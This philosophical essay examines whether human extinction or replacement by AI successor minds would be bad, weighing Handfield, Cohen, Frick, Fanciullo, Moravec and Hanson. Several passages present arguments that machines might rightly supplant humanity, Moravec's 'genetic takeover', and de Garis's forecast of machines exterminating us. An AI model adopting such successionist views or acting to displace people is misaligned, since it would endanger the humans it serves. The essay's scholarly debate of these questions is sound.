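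Cancer research aims to help people live, and successor minds could not achieve that aim after humanity had died out. A cure found a week after the last human death would save nobody. Extinction would also eliminate cancer, but no researcher would count that as success. The same goes for most of medicine and for much other work that people do for the benefit of later human beings. Successors could continue some traditions, such as performing Bach's music, but someone who organises a village's saint's day usually wants the villagers' grandchildren to celebrate it. A person who pictures her family in the future would lose that picture if only machines remained, unless she could come to regard them as her children, as the roboticist Hans Moravec has proposed.

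### Lenman's childless generation

Ten years before Scheffler's lectures, James Lenman connected the fear of extinction with the future of our projects in *On becoming extinct* (2002). In *A good exit*, the philosopher Toby Handfield reports that Lenman compared our dismay at imminent extinction to the feelings of people who had planned on having children and find that they cannot. Nobody has injured them, but one of their most cherished hopes has failed. A generation that discovers it is the last is in the same position on a larger scale, because its movements and enterprises needed successors to carry them on. Handfield thinks this is the best explanation available for our dismay.

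Human beings will die out at some time, so some generation will be the last and suffer this loss. Lenman wrote that "from an impersonal standpoint, it makes no very obvious difference" when this happens. Each generation still has good reasons of its own to want extinction to come later, though other considerations can outweigh them.

Lenman argues that an early end to humanity would not be tragic in the way a child's death is. Whether humanity is now in its childhood or its old age depends on how long it lasts. A species has no normal course of life ahead of it, as a child does, unless history has some goal, which few people now believe. Handfield compares two possible histories of humanity, one in which a population the size of New York's lives for a fairly short period and one in which a population the size of Swindon's lasts far longer. Each life in the first history has an equally good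 counterpart in the second, so the histories differ only in how far the lives are spread out in time, and Handfield sees no reason to prefer the longer one.

The comparison with childlessness can support two different conclusions about machines, depending on why people want children. Suppose a couple wanted a child partly so that someone would take over the family bakery. A gifted apprentice could do that instead. If they also wanted to raise a son or daughter, the apprentice would not fulfill that wish. Similarly, machine successors could keep the last generation's enterprises from collapsing, but they would do nothing for people who wanted children.

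### Handfield's tragic conflict

Handfield turns these thoughts into an argument about when humanity ought to end. Because the universe will be habitable for only a finite time, he argues, humanity can delay extinction but not avoid it. Some generation must therefore be last, and it will probably see its projects cut short. He uses "last generation" to mean everyone close enough to the end to suffer seriously from this, which may include several ordinary generations.

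Suppose that this generation can postpone the end by having children. It benefits because somebody will carry on its projects. Its children become the last generation and suffer the loss instead, but they cannot say that the delay made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. On a person-affecting view, then, the delay benefits some people and harms no one. The children can reason in the same way when they grow up, as can every later generation, so person-affecting reasons systematically favour going on.

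New births can seem only to postpone the loss, since each generation passes it to the next. Mark Johnston, reviewing Scheffler's book, asked whether life was a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money and ruins whoever comes last. If our work had value only because later people continued it, and theirs only because still later people did, a guaranteed end would seem to make all of it worthless. Handfield avoids this by assuming that projects need to continue only for a substantial time. He says that if people gave up philosophy soon after his death, it would threaten his projects more than Plato's.

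He sets out the benefits of delay in a simple model. If there will be *n* generations in all, the well-being *w* of any one of them is

*w*(*n*) = *p* + *s*(*n*)

Here *p* stands for the private goods that the generation both produces and enjoys, such as its pleasures and comforts. The shared goods, *s*(*n*), are those it gets from later generations that take up its projects, so they depend on how many later generations there are and what they do. Shared goods can be negative. Handfield thinks our own lives might go worse if our descendants committed vicious injustices, or destroyed the greatest works of art and replaced them with kitsch. We would then have a person-affecting reason to stop having children, even if our descendants enjoyed themselves. He thinks this is unlikely, because people whose practices we found so hateful would hardly be our cultural descendants.

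Impartial reasons also depend on how good the lives of the extra people would be. Handfield adopts the optimistic view that adding people can make the world better, because it is the view most favourable to a long future and he wants to show that extinction may be best even so. He makes two assumptions. The first, *better-with*, is that it is better for a population to exist than not if everyone in it would be above some sufficiently high level of well-being. The second, *better-without*, is that it is better for a population not to exist if everyone in it would be below some sufficiently low level. For the second, he doesn't need to assume that creating miserable people harms them, only that it makes the world worse.

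The tragic conflict arises when the next generation would have terrible lives but would keep its parents' projects going. The parents then have a strong reason to have children, although it would be better, impartially, if the children never existed. Conditions must be bad for everyone still to come, because later generations might flourish and make up for a bad century or two. Handfield thinks conditions eventually will be that bad. The Earth will become too hot to live on millions of years before the Sun swells and engulfs it, in about five billion years, and moving to another solar system only delays the problem.

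If creating people with wretched lives harms them, the parents' position is morally even worse, because they would be harming innocent people to protect their own projects. Handfield says extinction might then be compulsory. He fears that a generation with so much to lose would fail to notice that it was time to stop having children.

This gives nobody a reason to end humanity soon. Handfield says that even after a nuclear war or severe climate change there would be some chance of recovery. The conflict at the end may be milder than he suggests, because people would have known for a very long time that the end was coming. A generation that grew up on a dying planet, with no prospect of leaving, would have little reason to begin a cathedral that took three hundred years to build. With fewer long projects underway, they would lose less from having a short future.

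Handfield's argument also gives little reason to prefer human successors to machines. In a note, he says that we would not benefit if an unrelated species of aliens happened to produce the cultural achievements we hope for from our descendants. But he requires only that the achievements be continuous with our own, not that members of our species produce them, and he thinks we should mainly fear cultural extinction. Machines that had learned from our books and taken over our research would presumably qualify, so they might add a good deal to our well-being. Finneron-Burns describes a scenario of Johann Frick's in which each human generation starts from scratch, unaware that earlier ones existed. On Handfield's model, those generations would add nothing to our well-being, even though they are human.

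Successors might even resolve the tragic conflict. If machines could thrive on a planet too hot for people, the last human generation could leave its projects to them instead of having children who would suffer. Anyone who cares about descendants only because they continue our projects therefore has a reason to want successors, at least if the machines' own lives would not be wretched. But this is a reason to have successors ready for a time when human lives can no longer be good. As long as people can have children who live well, those children can continue the same projects.

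### Unfinished business

Some philosophers think that, apart from any loss to the living, ending human history now would be bad because it would leave something unfinished. Bennett (1978), in *On maximizing happiness*, held that only the welfare of actual people counts, whether they live now or later, so he could not appeal to the happiness of people who might never exist. He still wanted humanity to continue, because he saw its history as an exciting story with long-term endeavours not yet complete, and felt that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon". Bennett regarded this as a personal preference and did not expect it to convince anyone else.

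Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, looks for a reason to avoid extinction that others could share. He distinguishes the value of continuing an activity from the value of completing it or bringing it closer to completion. Art has only the first kind of value, since there is no point at which it would be complete. Science has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, and every generation can build on the results of the last. Knutzen finds his reason in projects like science, provided that their goals are worth reaching.

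He excludes the kind of unfinished business that many people would put first, such as making sure that nobody goes hungry. That may be more urgent than launching another space probe, but it is a reason to feed people if they exist, not a reason for humanity to continue, because if there were no people, nobody would be hungry. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere, however, might be a reason to continue.

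Knutzen also denies that the value of finishing science is just the value of the better lives it would bring. He thinks discovering a unified theory of physics would be meaningful even if it made nobody happier. Meaning and welfare could conflict if, for example, humanity could either fulfil its cultural potential in a short time or achieve little over a much longer time, with the same average welfare but more in total. Knutzen thinks there is some reason to choose the shorter future, but does not say how strong it is. This leaves him open to Fanciullo's argument that views which add another value to the welfare of future lives cannot plausibly resolve conflicts between the two. The objection is fair, but people often weigh meaning against comfort in their own lives without a formula, and the lack of one doesn't show that meaning counts for nothing.

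Machines seem well suited to finishing humanity's work. Knutzen compares science to a relay race that lasts for several lifetimes, in which the early runners share in the victory although they never see the finish. A team can't win an ordinary relay by giving the baton to a faster outsider, so one might say that humanity can't finish its own business if something else completes it. But if humans built the last runner for this purpose and taught it everything they knew, it is not obviously an outsider. Knutzen also thinks it would be strangely narcissistic to care most about our own small contribution, and that we can find the achievements important in themselves. If so, it would seem almost as narcissistic to insist that the physicist who completes the theory must be human.

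Knutzen suggests that a collective project may be meaningful only if enough of its participants find it meaningful. A machine that printed out the final theory without understanding or caring about it might not meet this condition. Successors that were curious about nature would meet it, and if they were better at physics than we are, our unfinished business would be a reason to hand the work to them.

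Knutzen accepts that this reason to avoid extinction would disappear if humanity ever completed its valuable goal-directed projects and had no new ones. Faster machines would bring that point sooner, and the reason would then no longer support their survival or ours. Bennett's own feeling is harder to transfer to machines, because he was attached to a story about mankind. A reader who wants to know what happens to a novel's characters would not be satisfied if the author killed them all and had someone else solve the mystery.

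### Debts to earlier generations

Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019) that we also owe something to the dead. Many earlier people gave up their lives, health or livelihoods for the good of posterity. If we end humanity, Kaczmarek and Beard say, we make those sacrifices less morally worthwhile, and so wrong the people who made them. They think this is true even if everyone alive agrees to extinction and no future people will exist to complain. The argument doesn't require that we make the dead worse off. A man who gambles away his aunt's life savings a year after her funeral may likewise wrong her, even if nothing can harm her any more.

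In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Finneron-Burns objects that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice, and that the argument depends on an unsupported assumption about existential benefits, which people supposedly get from coming into existence. A soldier who died in 1944 so that others could be free illustrates the first problem. Millions of people have lived in freedom since, so his sacrifice has already done a great deal of good. Extinction would waste it only if it was also for the sake of people not yet born, and if it would be good for them to exist. The argument is more convincing when the main benefits are still to come, as they are for someone who gave up good farmland to plant an oak forest for her great-great-grandchildren.

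Whether successors could honour these sacrifices depends on what people made them for. An astronomer who ruined her eyesight cataloguing stars might be delighted that machines were using the catalogue. But a miner who worked double shifts so that his grandchildren could become doctors did it for his family, not for machines. Many people who made sacrifices for posterity had their own children or country in mind, so this argument is a stronger objection to replacement than the argument from unfinished business.

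The hopes of the dead are still not a very strong reason to keep having children. The miner's grandchildren did become doctors, and he could hardly demand that every later generation have children for his sake. If living women do not want to become pregnant, the hopes of the dead cannot oblige them to. At most, the dead give us a reason not to throw away what they left us while there are people who would like to have it.

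### What machines could not supply

People have some reasons to care about the future that successor minds could not satisfy, and nearly all of these involve human descendants. Some people want grandchildren or want their community to go on, and others have worked to help patients not yet born. Replacement would defeat these ordinary wishes even if it were painless and the machines loved human art. People who have such wishes but have never thought about the human species as such would be affected too.

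But these wishes count as reasons for living people only as long as those people hold them. James's characters want children and cannot have them, unlike a generation that freely chose to have none. Any members of that generation who still wanted descendants would have a serious complaint if the others prevented it. If nobody wanted human descendants any more, an objection to replacement would need another basis, such as humanity's final value.

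These wishes also do not require a future without artificial minds. A grandmother who wants her family to continue would get her wish if people and conscious machines lived side by side.

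## Exchanging a valuable thing for a better one: is humanity worth keeping for its own sake?

If a generation wanted no human descendants, replacing humanity would not deprive its members of grandchildren they hoped for. If letting humanity be replaced would still be wrong, humanity must be worth keeping for its own sake, and even someone with no loyalty to the species must have some reason to keep it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a reason of roughly this kind in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), although his favourite examples were things like statues and an Oxford college.

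### Cohen's statue

Cohen argues for a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with more valuable ones. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes his example of a fine statue that somebody must destroy to make a somewhat better one. Cohen thinks that anyone who happily makes this exchange wrongly treats the old statue as if it had "the merely instrumental value of being a vessel of aesthetic value".

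People who want to maximise value think that if a statue worth 100 points is replaced by one worth 105, the gain covers the loss and leaves nothing to regret. We rightly think like this about money. If one of your ten-dollar bills blows away and you find another on the pavement, you have no reason to miss the first. Cohen objects that maximisers treat the statue like the bill.

He distinguishes this from personal attachment. A woman may treasure a chipped jug because it was her grandmother's, but a stranger has no reason to prefer it to a better jug. The statue is worth keeping as the particular valuable thing it is, and a stranger can see that. The loyalty to humanity that Williams defended is more like the woman's feeling for the jug. If humanity is like the statue, Larry Page has a reason to keep it even if he feels nothing for it.

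A maximiser values humanity only for the happiness, knowledge and other goods it contains, and so thinks that anything that would contain more should replace it. *Eigenism* (2026), a proposal for an ethics that covers both humans and AI, calls this "the temptation of replacement". If the resources that support one human life could support many contented digital minds, a utilitarian calculation favours the digital minds. Cohen's bias would allow someone to accept that calculation, and admit that the machines would be happier and wiser than we are, but still think that humanity should stay because it is valuable and already here.

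The bias toward keeping existing valuable things counts less against gradual change than against replacement. Repairing a statue's nose, for example, does not replace the statue. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) conclude in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* that the bias gives no sweeping objection to enhancing humans with technology, and may even support enhancements that preserve our valuable features.

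### How much better must the replacement be?

Cohen didn't think we should keep everything valuable at any price. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, puts the condition for an exchange in a formula. If *x* is the value of the existing thing and *y* the value of its replacement, we should make the exchange only if

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*)

Here Δ(*x*) is the extra weight the existing thing has because it is that particular thing. If humanity is worth 100 and its extra weight is 20, successors worth 125 would justify the exchange, but successors worth 115 would not.

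Cohen does not quantify the extra weight. In a draft of the essay, he asked readers not to expect him to say how far we should honour the truth in conservatism when it conflicts with other truths. Harry (2007) partly disagrees with him about this in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a blog post that otherwise warmly recommends the paper.

The omission matters a great deal for replacement because successionists usually imagine vast numbers of minds living far better lives than ours. If that future would be a thousand times as good as a human one, humanity's extra weight would have to be at least 999 times its ordinary value to prevent the exchange. A museum that applied the same ratio to its statues would refuse to give up one good statue for something 900 times as valuable. Extra weight could instead grow much faster than value, so that it is small for a statue and enormous for humanity. Bader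 considers biases like this and notes that they would make us save a few masterpieces rather than many lesser works that were worth more in total. That may be acceptable, but Cohen does not argue for it. His view gives us a clear reason to refuse a slightly better successor, but it does not settle whether we should refuse a vastly better one.

Bader's next objection is that people who opposed the exchange ought to be glad of it afterwards. Once successors exist, they are particular valuable things too, so they also get extra weight. Suppose that humanity is worth 100 plus an extra weight of 20, and that the successors will be worth 110 plus an extra weight of 22. Beforehand, the exchange looks bad because we would give up 120 to get 110. Afterwards, we find that we gave up 120 and got 132.

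Cohen's bias gives a reason to keep humanity only until it is replaced, after which it gives a reason to keep the replacement. This is less strange than it sounds. The girl in Parfit's example had a reason to wait before having a child, and ten years later she can still be glad that this child exists. Nebel finds a similar oddity in another case. Suppose we discovered a fake second volume of Aristotle's *Poetics*, written by Averroes, and could recover the lost original only by destroying the fake. Nebel thinks we would have reason to do so, whereas Cohen's bias favors the fake because it is the one that exists. Similarly, if our successors could bring humans back only by giving up their own place, Cohen's bias would give them a reason to refuse.

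Bader suspects the mistake was to treat a particular thing's importance as an extra quantity of value. It might be better to say that existing things have a status we must respect. Most people already think this about human beings, whom we may not kill to make room for happier ones. Nebel similarly proposes conservative protection for valuable beings for whom things can go well or badly, out of concern for their good. Living people clearly qualify, so his principle gives a reason not to replace them by force. It is much less clear that things can go well or badly for a species, so the principle may give no reason against humanity ending peacefully and voluntarily.

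### Ten trillion lives, all at once or in turn

Johann Frick deals with humanity directly in *On the survival of humanity* (2017). He begins with the reason many philosophers have given for wanting humanity to survive, which he calls the argument from additional lives. The argument is that, other things being equal, we should maximise the number of happy lives ever lived, and the longer humanity lasts, the more of them there will be.

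Two possible histories each contain ten trillion people, all equally happy and all living exactly a hundred years. In the first, they all live at once, spread across many planets, and have no children, so humanity ends after a century. In the second, a billion people live at a time for ten thousand generations, so humanity lasts a million years. Both histories contain the same number of happy lives, so the argument from additional lives gives no reason to prefer the second. If the first had one more happy person, the argument would favour it. Yet most people who want humanity to continue would surely choose the second, so they must want something besides additional happy lives.

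Handfield would see no reason to choose the million years. Someone who agrees with him can still accept the argument from additional lives, but it is a poor defence of human beings because happy machines are additional lives too.

Frick also denies that adding happy people generally makes the world better. He defends the intuition of neutrality, which is that over a wide range of well-being an extra person makes the world neither better nor worse. The philosopher John Broome objects that this kind of neutrality is greedy. Suppose a couple has a happy child, and the birth leaves an older sibling somewhat worse off. The harm to the sibling is bad and the new life is neutral, so the whole change ought to be bad. But if we cannot rank populations of different sizes, the whole change may come out as neither better nor worse, despite the harm. Frick replies that the intuition doesn't have to rule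 out this result.

That reply could create a problem in a case of replacement. If new lives can cancel out harms, a large enough population of happy machines might cancel out the harm done to the people they displaced. Comparing the two populations would then not show that the exchange was bad, and anyone who thought it was bad would have to appeal to the rights of the displaced people or to the value of humanity itself.

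Frick thinks that humanity has final value, as great works of art and wonders of nature do, and that the right response is to want it to survive. Some valuable things, such as a concert, call for a different response. We should savour a concert while it lasts, and it would be silly to try to keep it going for ever. But a language or a species can survive for a very long time if people take care of it, and someone who sees its value will want it to. Humanity's final value is therefore a reason to prefer that it survive for a million years rather than for one crowded century. It doesn't require a larger population, because a person can cherish something without wanting more instances of it.

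### Replanting the forest

Finneron-Burns thinks this last point creates a problem for Frick. We can cherish the Great Sphinx of Giza without building more sphinxes because it lasts, but humans die. If what we cherish is individual humans, and cherishing them never requires us to create more, we could cherish everyone alive and still let the species end. Frick has told her that he does not intend this. She suggests that humanity is more like a forest than the Sphinx. Someone who values a forest need not plant other forests, but must plant new trees in that one, or it will disappear as the old trees die.

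Frick can probably accept all of this. The forester plants saplings to keep the forest going, and she can stop when there are enough. People would likewise need to have enough children to keep humanity going, but not as many as possible. Finneron-Burns asks how many that is and finds no clear answer. But foresters can keep a forest going without knowing the smallest number of trees that would still make a forest.

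The comparison leaves Frick with a harder question, because if the value lies in the forest rather than its trees, the forest can survive the replacement of every tree. Suppose a forester plants a faster-growing spruce whenever an oak dies. Two centuries later there is still a forest on the hill, and it still provides the shade that some people valued, but the ancient oak wood that others valued is gone. Whether machines could replace humans in the same way depends on what makes humanity valuable.

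### Humans or their capacities

Finneron-Burns quotes Frick's answer that humanity is special because of its capacities for language, rational thought, art and science, its sensitivity to moral reasons, and its sense of history. Successors might have all of these, and might be less likely to lose them in a pandemic.

Capacities of this kind may not explain why extinction would be bad. Owen Clifton's paper *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, announced by Queen's University, examines the idea that postponing extinction matters because it keeps rational activity going. Clifton finds that this idea faces much the same objections as utilitarianism, in a stronger form. Critics of utilitarianism say we have reason to make existing people happy but not to create happy people. Clifton argues that we likewise have reason to make existing people rational but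 not to create rational people.

The critics also say that utilitarians cannot explain why losing a utopian future would be terrible but losing a dystopian one would not, since a large enough dystopia might contain more total happiness. The value of rational activity seems no better an explanation, because an efficient tyranny could employ millions of very capable planners. If Clifton is right, cleverness is no reason to build the machines or to go on having children.

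Frick can reply by borrowing Cohen's distinction. The statue is valuable because it is beautiful, but we ought to keep the statue itself, so an equally beautiful one across town does not make it all right to smash this one. Similarly, it may be that humanity is valuable because of its capacities, but that we ought to keep humanity itself. Successors with the same capacities would be a second valuable thing alongside it. On this interpretation, Frick's view protects human beings, but it would protect the successors just as much once they existed, and it favours keeping both.

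This works well against successors who are strangers to us, such as visiting aliens, but less well against machines that humans have built and taught. A statue is a single object that lasts, but nobody now alive will be here in two hundred years, so the particular thing we are supposed to keep must be some kind of continuity between generations. Frick himself thinks that much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost in his case where each human generation starts from scratch. If knowledge of the past matters that much, machines that had read Homer and remembered their makers might preserve this continuity better than those humans would.

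A defender of humanity can insist that biological descent is part of what defines the human line, but she then has to explain why descent should matter to someone who feels no kinship with other humans.

History might give everyone a reason to keep humanity. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that a thing can be valuable for its own sake partly because of its historical significance. A maximiser who accepts this can explain many of Cohen's examples without any special bias, because an old statue with an important past is worth more than its beauty suggests. *Conservatism Reconsidered* likewise argues that our judgements about Cohen's examples do not support his thesis over ordinary theories of value, but it offers another case, Mirrored Histories, that does support the thesis for those who share his attitude. Whichever theory is right, successors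 could not copy our history, since they would not be the species that first proved there are infinitely many primes, however good they were at mathematics.

This is probably the best reply available to Frick, but it has a gap. The proof and the eradication of smallpox will remain human achievements after the last human has died. Children born in the year 5000 will have done none of these things. They will be connected to Euclid by descent and education, and machines could receive the same education. So someone who thinks Euclid gives us a reason to have those children, and not merely to look after his books, is again relying on descent.

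Frick also calls humanity's capacities unique, and rarity can make a thing more valuable. Finneron-Burns suggests that the Sphinx may be so valuable because there is only one. This would give us a reason not to build our equals. But it would also mean that humanity lost part of its value once somebody built them, which weakens the case for keeping humanity just when it needs defending. *Eigenism* also makes irreplaceability central, giving individuals, human or artificial, the most moral weight when they bring something irreplaceable to the community. It measures this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that credits each member of a group with the average difference they make to what the group achieves. A billion interchangeable copies of one digital mind would add rather little, however contented they were, which answers the argument from sheer numbers. But this approach protects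 people only so far as they contribute something that machines can't, whereas Cohen's statue doesn't have to contribute anything to be worth keeping.

### Weighing an added value

Fanciullo doubts that humanity has any such extra value, because nobody can say how much it would count. In a small-scale version of his argument, a thousand more people will live if humanity continues, and each life is either barely worth living (+1) or barely not worth living (−1). If all thousand lives are worth living, it is better for humanity to continue. If none are, Fanciullo assumes that extinction is better, and that even believers in final value would agree. If the lives change from +1 to −1 one at a time, at some point continuing stops being better than extinction.

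Someone who counts only welfare can say exactly when extinction becomes better than continuing. If each good life counts as +1 and each bad one as −1, 500 good lives and 500 bad ones total zero, while 499 and 501 total −2, which makes extinction better. Someone who believes humanity has final value must also choose a point. If she also switches at −2, humanity's final value is too small to outweigh one life changing from barely good to barely bad. If she gives it a weight of 100, she will favour continuing until there are 450 good lives and 550 bad ones. She then has to explain why the weight is 100 and not 300, and Fanciullo thinks any answer would be arbitrary.

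She might say that the two outcomes are too different to compare exactly. Fanciullo takes an example from Parfit, who asked whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. Neither seems greater, but they aren't exactly equal either, since one more good paper by Einstein would not have put him ahead. Perhaps extinction and a slightly unhappy human future can't be compared exactly either. Fanciullo replies that as the future gets unhappier, it must still become definitely worse than extinction at some point, and she can't say where that point is either. He admits that this doesn't prove her wrong, since there may be a correct weight that nobody knows how to find.

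Frick would not be surprised, since he says at the outset that he takes no stand on how strong our reasons are to ensure humanity's survival. Fanciullo has since become more hopeful about some such views. In *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), he distinguishes views on which humanity has its added value unconditionally from views on which it has that value only under certain conditions. He finds that many of the conditional views avoid the earlier objections entirely, although they have drawbacks of their own and still face a further challenge.

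Humanity might have final value only while human lives are, on the whole, worth living. Similarly, a marriage can be worth preserving for its own sake so long as neither spouse terrorises the other. If one does, the marriage loses that value, so there is no need to weigh it against the misery.

In his earlier paper Fanciullo complained that a value with this condition would hardly ever matter, because it would decide between survival and extinction only when the good and bad in people's lives exactly cancelled out. But in a choice about replacement, the alternative to humanity is a world of successor minds, not an empty one. Suppose a human future would contain good lives with 1,000 units of welfare in total, a machine future would contain 1,200, and humanity has a final value of 300 as long as people's lives are good. Keeping humanity would then be better, by 1,300 to 1,200, but replacement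 would be better if the machines' welfare rose to 1,400. Conditional final value can therefore matter a great deal here, but the figure of 300 is as arbitrary as Fanciullo predicted. The successors might also have a final value of their own. If it were as great as ours, the two would cancel out, and the case for humanity would again rest on Cohen's bias towards what already exists.

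## Hans Moravec's proposal to regard machines as our children

When we appeal to loyalty to humanity or to Cohen's bias towards existing things, we treat successors as newcomers who would take our place. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought of them as our children. Parents don't usually feel that their children are replacing them, and if intelligent machines are our children too, our family would carry on in a world of machines.

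### From genes to culture

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec starts from two kinds of inheritance, genes and knowledge. Other animals get nearly everything that makes them what they are from their genes. Humans also inherit a growing stock of knowledge that earlier people kept in their brains, in libraries and eventually in computers. This stock changes much faster than genes do, and printing made it change faster still. But much of what each person learns is lost when they die.

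Culture still needs people to keep it going. Moravec expected machines to do more and more of this work until they could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Culture would then pass from one generation of machines to the next, and our DNA would be "out of a job". He called this a genetic takeover, a term he borrowed from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith. Cairns-Smith had suggested that the first living things were clay crystals, and that carbon-based genes grew up among them and eventually did without the clay, as Moravec expected machines to do without us.

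Moravec expected machines to equal humans within forty years, by 2028. In the book's prologue, he writes that we will benefit for a time from our artificial children's work, but sooner or later they will leave to seek their own fortunes, and we will fade away like aged parents. Torres, in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, quotes a 1989 article in which Moravec, by his own description, "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century". In a 1995 *Wired* article catalogued by Elon University, he said that robots were much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children were.

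Elsewhere in the book, Moravec uses less gentle language and describes the human race as "usurped by its own artificial progeny". To usurp is to take power from someone who still holds it, so the comparison with ageing parents fits only the peaceful version of his story.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, adopted the phrase "mind children" a few years later. Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, answered that they will, "but they will be our children". He imagined people replacing their worn-out organs, then parts of their brains, until nothing biological was left. Since we would be turning ourselves into machines, he saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them". That is reasonable for a woman who has replaced her brain piece by piece and still remembers her childhood, but not for a machine that somebody builds from scratch, and Minsky wanted to include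 both. He also asked who should decide what the mind children would be like, and left the question open. (Derek Shiller has since argued that we should choose whichever children would have the best lives, even if they are machines.)

Some people in Silicon Valley still conflate the two ideas. Spinney (2026) reports in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* that a dinner party host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, because people could upload their minds instead.

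The AI researcher Hugo de Garis doubted that humanity would ever agree to have such children. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he predicted that "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who would go to war to stop them, would fight later this century and that billions of people would die. On balance de Garis sided with the Cosmists, although he believed that the machines might exterminate us. His forecast is very speculative, but he saw that building such machines, unlike having a baby, gives other people reason to fear for their lives, a difficulty that talk of children tends to hide.

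### Hanson's argument from changing values

The economist Robin Hanson has done the most to turn Moravec's image into an argument. His Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) calls future AIs "literally our descendants". He thinks evolution has made us wary of rivals who live alongside us, even those as similar to us as our cousins, but indulgent towards our descendants, even those very different from us. People who picture AI as an alien fleet approaching Earth are wary of something that doesn't exist yet and will exist only if we make it.

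Hanson says that our human descendants will have values we would find alien, in reply to the common objection that AIs might. In Info-Tech's interview *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he says that our ancestors of thousands of years ago would be impressed by our possessions but might not want to acknowledge us, because we have abandoned their gods, stopped worshipping them and thrown away many of their traditions. We still regard ourselves as their heirs, and he expects AIs to regard themselves as ours.

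Hanson recently restated the argument in *AI is Acceleration*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that descendants have always changed their values, even when their ancestors disapproved, and have eventually become powerful enough to win most conflicts with ancestors who were still alive. Their ancestors made great sacrifices for them anyway. He expects AIs to continue this pattern, and says we would need "unprecedented powers over descendants" to prevent it.

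The strongest version of the argument is that anyone who rejects artificial successors for having alien values must also reject human descendants with equally alien values. Human descendants will eventually have such values. Hardly anyone thinks we should therefore stop having children or control every future generation. So alien values are not a good enough reason to reject artificial successors.

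In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, Hanson predicts that the world's population will start to fall within a few decades, and that insular, fertile groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, who have long doubled in number about every twenty years, will overtake today's dominant culture within a few centuries. If he is right, a secular biologist today might have more in common with a machine that had learned from her papers than with most humans alive in 2400. If she wants posterity to share her values, perhaps she should prefer machine descendants to human ones.

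Most secular people would probably still prefer the humans. They might dislike an Amish world, but they wouldn't think humanity had ended. This suggests shared values aren't their only reason for wanting people to continue. Hanson has a good answer to someone who objects to artificial successors only because their values would differ from ours. But someone who is loyal to human beings, or who wants grandchildren, can accept everything he says about values and still object.

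It is also uncertain whether human values will ever become as alien as a machine's might be. The game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases two debates about this in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, suggested that people's core values, such as experiencing happiness, have changed much less than their customs. Hanson replied that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought that an average ancient Greek would find a lot of good in our world once the shock wore off, and said he would be mostly fine with a galaxy-wide civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BC.

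A reader of Overcoming Bias made a similar point with a hunter-gatherer from the Neolithic. Most of the modern world would be incomprehensible to him, but he would see families, love and beauty, and could care about such a future. He could not care about a future of empty, spotless houses kept by machines that wanted only to clean. Another comment, apparently Hanson's, was that the range of values human minds can come up with "seems plenty terrifying enough". The range is certainly wide, since Roman crowds enjoyed watching men kill each other. But the Romans also loved their children and wrote touching epitaphs for their dogs, and every people known to history has cared about something we would recognise.

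Hanson has also used his argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose September 2025 book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that training a mind tells us little about what it will want once it is powerful, and that few possible minds feel joy. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* Hanson replied that their argument would condemn every generation of descendants that selection or training had changed, whether or not they were machines. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, apparently Yudkowsky or Soares, answered that joy lasts because creatures who have it deliberately make others who have it. Most ways of banging iron together do not produce an engine, but a competent engineer can still improve one. This is a fair reply, though human parents don't engineer their children's capacity for joy. Babies are born with it, while the builders of artificial children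 would have to put it there or hope that it appeared.

### How far machines resemble children

Hanson insists that he means "descendant" literally. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he uses the word for any later thing that resembles an earlier one because the earlier one caused it to. He accepts that this covers novels, computer viruses and even pebbles that somebody has kicked. AIs easily qualify, but so do things we owe nothing to, such as the pebbles. Hanson therefore says that the descendants that most deserve our indulgence are those that inherit more of our features, most need our support, are likely to spread widely and "least hurt other descendants". The last condition is awkward for a defender of replacement because human children are our descendants too, and successors that killed them or took what they needed to live would fail it badly.

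It is also unclear why we should want what natural selection favours. A man could spread his genes very widely by donating to every sperm bank in the country, but few men feel they ought to. One of Hanson's readers asked why a far-sighted therapsid, an extinct ancestor of mammals, should have cared whether mice would exist 200 million years later.

Moravec's case is stronger on resemblance, at least since companies began to train AIs on human writing. A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote, and it picks up our languages, much of our knowledge and our ways of arguing and joking. It also learns how people lie and flatter. No child could read a thousandth as much. In Lantz's paraphrase of their exchange, Hanson told Grace that ChatGPT cares about *Star Trek* versus *Star Wars* because we made it care, and she replied that it can briefly pretend to care.

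A machine can learn from writing what people say about hunger or grief, but that doesn't give it a stomach or anyone to lose. A baby has feelings long before it has words, whereas a language model has the words first, and nobody knows whether feelings come with them. Inherited nature also limits how much anyone can remake a child. One of Hanson's readers remarked that it is sadly easy to convince a human that he is Jesus but very hard to convince him that he is the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2024, however, researchers at Anthropic got a version of their model Claude to describe itself as the bridge by strengthening the pattern inside it that represented the bridge.

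Machines could have something like an upbringing. Hanson says that we pressure young people to act as if they share our values until they do, and that companies will do the same with AIs because customers want it. But another reader objected that psychopaths also grow up among people, and many of them learn to charm others without caring about them. Upbringing works on most children because they are born ready to form attachments, and even a careful upbringing does not turn a wolf cub into a dog.

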